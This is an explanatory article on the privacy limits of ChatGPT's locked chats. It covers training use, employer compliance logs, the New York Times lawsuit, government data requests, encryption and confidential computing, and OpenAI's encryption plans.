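On personal plans, OpenAI may train its models on a locked chat if the model-improvement setting is on. Turning the setting off early keeps more chats out of training, because the exclusion OpenAI describes in *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers only new conversations.

OpenAI doesn't say whether a new message in an old chat counts as a new conversation. This matters for locked chats, which people often keep to continue later. Suppose the user began the lymphoma chat in September, turned the setting off in November and then added a message about side effects. Starting another locked chat after changing the setting avoids the uncertainty.

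If a user rates a ChatGPT answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI mentions no exception for locked chats. Rating a poor answer about nausea could therefore let OpenAI train on the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the worry about telling the employer. For this reason, it is best not to rate answers in a locked chat.

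If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may control whether OpenAI can train on the teenager's conversations. That may include locked chats the parent can't open.

People may read some chats too. OpenAI allows a limited number of its staff and outside contractors to see user content for four reasons:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to help a user who has contacted support, or to fix a fault in the product
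- to handle legal matters
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out.

OpenAI says it restricts this access to people who need it and logs every use. Turning off the model-improvement setting stops access only for that purpose. OpenAI tells users that it sends selected content to outside companies for labelling and safety work, so the Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* does not reveal a secret.

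The safety checks also continue after a user locks a chat. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse among the reasons the company monitors content on its platforms. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material that it finds, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

### Accounts that an employer or school manages

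The user in the lymphoma example hasn't told their employer about the chemotherapy. If they wrote about it in the company's Enterprise account, locking the chat doesn't hide it from the company. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, messages from locked chats in Enterprise and Edu workspaces still go into the logs of the Compliance Platform, which feeds workspace records into an organization's own legal and security software. The PIN doesn't block authorized access to those logs.

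An administrator can't unlock an employee's chats in ChatGPT, and only the workspace owner can grant permission to collect the messages. The organization then connects software that downloads the logs. Some of these programs help lawyers search for evidence, and others scan for confidential information leaving the company. The messages are therefore more likely to reach an investigator or an automated filter than the employee's boss. OpenAI records each request for the data but doesn't mention notifying the employee.

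The platform holds its logs for 30 days. OpenAI advises organizations that want to keep them longer to download them continuously, and the downloaded copies then follow the organization's own rules. An employee who deletes a locked chat or resets the PIN may therefore destroy only their own copy, while the employer keeps another. If the reset erased useful work, the employer may still have the text, but nobody can restore the chat to the account.

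What employers can read on the Business plan is less clear. The Compliance Platform is only for Enterprise and Edu, but OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users of all managed accounts, including Business ones, that an administrator may be able to access, export, keep or delete their conversations, depending on the organization's setup and local law. The warning doesn't mention locked chats, so employees on a Business plan can't be sure that locking a chat keeps its text out of an export.

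The organization can also choose to share its data with OpenAI for training, which is off by default for business accounts. Employees can't make that choice themselves.

An employer can later gain control of a ChatGPT account that an employee opened with a work email address. If the employer verifies its domain with OpenAI, the administrator may gain access to the account's data, presumably including chats the employee had already locked. A personal account with a private email address avoids this problem, as long as the user checks which account is active before typing.

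### The New York Times lawsuit

Courts can override OpenAI's retention rules. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team (now Business) plans and most customers who build on OpenAI's models, but not Enterprise or Edu.

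For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that people on the affected plans had deleted. *Encryption Could Be Coming to ChatGPT, Says Sam Altman* reports that the order applied to temporary chats too. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and that it had not given the data to the *Times*.

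The publishers also sought a separate set of conversations to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first asked for 1.4 billion chats. The demand shrank to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI planned to remove names, passwords and other identifying details. The publishers rejected its offer to search the sample for relevant chats instead of handing over all of it.

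In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample. In a letter to the judge that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users regardless of relevance. The privacy objection was fair, since nearly all of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the *Times*. But the lawsuit was partly about what ChatGPT had written, so the chats were also evidence of OpenAI's own conduct. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected all this data.

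District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, so OpenAI still had to produce the de-identified sample. Stein noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and found that removing personal details and restricting who could see the chats protected users' privacy well enough. Only people working on the case, such as the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants, may see the sample.

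Users couldn't lock chats during the period the sample covers. Someone may have since locked a 2023 conversation that was included, but that wouldn't have removed it from the sample.

### Warrants and government requests

Police usually want one person's data rather than a random sample like the one the *Times* wanted. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported what it described as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's information about a user. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The prompts were harmless (one imagined Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*), but investigators asked OpenAI to use them to identify who had typed them. A PIN wouldn't have made any difference, because OpenAI was searching its own records.

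OpenAI publishes the number of requests it gets from governments. The table combines its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with its latest totals. The figures in brackets show how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data. The 2026 totals don't include these figures.

| Period | Account details, such as name and payments | Content, such as chats and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
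| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content grew elevenfold between the first and last periods in the table but are still rare for a service of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users and disclosed content from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every 9.5 million users. US national security requests are counted separately, and the law allows OpenAI to report them only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for that half-year.

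Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI discloses data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Private parties can also demand data in a civil case, such as a divorce. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing their data in such a case, where legally possible and appropriate. The table's figures exclude civil requests, so they don't show how often a spouse or former employer obtains someone's chats.

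A court can order a user to hand over relevant conversations, locked or not, so a spouse's lawyer may not need to go through OpenAI. Deleting them once a lawsuit is likely can get the user into trouble for destroying evidence. Conversations with ChatGPT don't have the legal confidentiality of conversations with a doctor or lawyer, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that they should. Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* treats this as an open and difficult legal question.

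### Why encryption doesn't keep OpenAI out

OpenAI can hand over a chat because it can read it, even though OpenAI encrypts data both in transit and at rest. A message about chemotherapy goes through these steps:

1. The user's phone encrypts the message and sends it to OpenAI. Someone running the café's Wi-Fi sees only scrambled data.
2. OpenAI's server decrypts the message.
3. The language model works out an answer from the readable text.
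4. The server encrypts the answer and sends it to the phone, which decrypts it.
5. OpenAI stores the conversation in encrypted form. A thief who stole the disk couldn't read it without the key.

Encryption at rest doesn't stop OpenAI from reading stored chats if OpenAI controls the key. It needs to decrypt them to show them on another device, search them or use them in Memory, and it can also decrypt them when it gets a warrant. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes an option for business customers to control the encryption keys themselves. This gives them more control over their stored data, but the model still has to process readable text.

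When two friends message each other on WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption keeps the keys on their phones, so WhatsApp's servers pass along text they can't read. In ChatGPT, the user is talking to software on OpenAI's servers, so the company is at one end of the conversation. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on data without decrypting it, but these are still far too slow for a large language model that has to answer in seconds.

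OpenAI could encrypt only the history. The user's phone would create a long random key, and after each answer OpenAI would keep only a copy encrypted with that key. To continue the chat, the phone would decrypt the earlier messages and send them to the model again. OpenAI would still see the text while answering, but it couldn't read the stored chat a month later or give a court a readable copy. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, stores its history roughly like this.

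With this option, OpenAI's servers couldn't search the encrypted chats or use them for Memory while the user was away, and a user who lost every copy of the key would lose the conversations. The four-digit PIN would be too short to replace the long key. Users would also have to trust OpenAI not to keep a second, readable copy while the model was answering.

### Hardware that shuts out its operator

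Confidential computing is designed to remove that last need for trust. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, and the hardware encrypts the memory it uses. The text is readable inside the protected part, but the company running the server isn't supposed to be able to read it, even if it fully controls the rest of the machine.

The user's phone must then check that it is connected to such a machine and not to an ordinary server, a process called attestation. When the server starts, its hardware calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it is loading. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. Before sending anything, the phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved software. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the message so that only the protected environment can decrypt it.

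With attestation, the phone can check which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved software secretly copied every message to a log, its hash would still match. Outside experts therefore need to be able to inspect the software, and everyone needs to see the same public list of versions, so that the company can't secretly give one person a special version.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's processor. It runs on servers with Apple's chips, deletes the data once it has answered and gives Apple's staff no way to log in. An outside relay hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to single out one person's requests. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers and offers researchers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. Users still have to trust Apple a great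 deal, because it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. Researchers can't check every machine in Apple's data centers for tampering.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which its owner Meta announced in 2025, lets AI summarize unread messages or suggest replies without giving Meta access to them. It also uses an outside relay and a public record of approved software kept by another company. The protected environment depends on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, so users have to trust those companies as well as Meta's software. Spreading the job across several companies makes it harder for one of them to cheat unnoticed, but a flaw in an AMD or Nvidia chip can weaken WhatsApp's protection.

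Researchers have found such flaws. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, describes an attack that extracts secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. It uses a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory. The researchers could use attestation keys taken from an Intel machine to make an unprotected environment pass as a protected one. A related attack from the same autumn, Battering RAM, needed about $50 of equipment and worked on an older type of memory.

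Both attacks need physical access to the server, and chip makers generally don't promise to stop attacks of that kind. A remote hacker would have trouble getting that access, but the operator of a data center, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, already has it. Private Processing therefore also depends on Meta guarding its own buildings, and on the relay making it hard to tell which server is handling a particular person's messages. Neither attack targeted Apple's servers, which use different chips. Even with these weaknesses, reading messages in such a system is far harder than opening a database to which a company already has the key.

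### What became of OpenAI's encryption plans

Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "very serious" about encryption for ChatGPT. According to Axios, OpenAI was likely to begin with temporary chats but had no timeline. Temporary chats were a sensible place to start because they don't need to be searchable or available to Memory.

The plan became more specific on 12 November 2025, during the dispute over the 20 million chats. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's "long-term roadmap" included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which means that the user's device encrypts them. Stuckey expected this to help make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, and promised more details "in the very near future". Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) connected the announcement with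 the lawsuit. OpenAI had a reason to announce the plan then, because a company can't hand over conversations it can't read.

Stuckey also wrote that automated systems would look for safety problems, and that a small team of people might review the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. But if OpenAI can't read a conversation, its reviewers can't either, unless the system has some way to release the text. He didn't explain how that would work or who would control it.

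OpenAI next turned to businesses that build on its models. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing for them, a system that looks for misuse across several conversations without showing them to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer either stores the content or holds the keys to it. If the system detects a problem, OpenAI learns only what kind it is and how serious. However, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for people to review. For these customers, the company has largely answered the question that Stuckey's post left open.

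On 25 November 2026 Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes prompts and answers staying encrypted within isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the product is at the alpha stage and has no published price. It also notes that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced a service in September that keeps business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys.

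OpenAI may eventually bring this to everyone. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), another Chinese report, calls the test a first step towards private intelligence for all in its headline, but says the test mainly concerns use at work. More than a year after Stuckey's post, OpenAI has not announced a release of client-side encryption for ordinary ChatGPT users. Locked chats aren't a first version of it, since they don't change what OpenAI can access.

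### Does the lock promise too much?

TechRadar wrote that locked chats sound great for privacy "until you read the fine print", because the PIN keeps out curious people but doesn't change what happens to the data. TechRadar is right about the data, but whether the feature misleads anyone depends on what people expect when they select "Lock chat".

Experience with browsers suggests that people overestimate what a lock protects. For years, browsers showed a padlock next to a web address to indicate an encrypted connection, and many people thought it meant the site itself was trustworthy. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the padlock meant. Google replaced it in Chrome two years later.

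WhatsApp's locked chats may add to the confusion. They are end-to-end encrypted, like its other personal chats, so WhatsApp can't read them. Someone who knows the feature from WhatsApp could easily assume that ChatGPT's locked chats work the same way.

A false sense of security could lead people to reveal more. In experiments published in 2013, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people with more control over releasing their personal information were more willing to disclose it, even when they faced a greater risk from others seeing it. The researchers didn't study chatbots, but a PIN might have a similar effect, since it lets users control who opens a chat on their phone but not who reads it at OpenAI.

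OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It offers the lock for shared screens and devices, where hiding a chat doesn't require end-to-end encryption. Its help page also states the lock's limits plainly near the top, which a company trying to deceive its users would be unlikely to do.

But people don't usually read a help page before tapping a menu, and OpenAI's launch publicity left those limits out. Elsewhere, the company advises users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review, which fits awkwardly with offering a feature for sensitive conversations. The name "locked chats" describes the feature fairly, though "hidden chats" might have raised fewer expectations. OpenAI could fix most of the problem by telling users in one sentence, on the screen where they confirm the lock, that OpenAI, and in some workspaces their employer, can still access the conversation.
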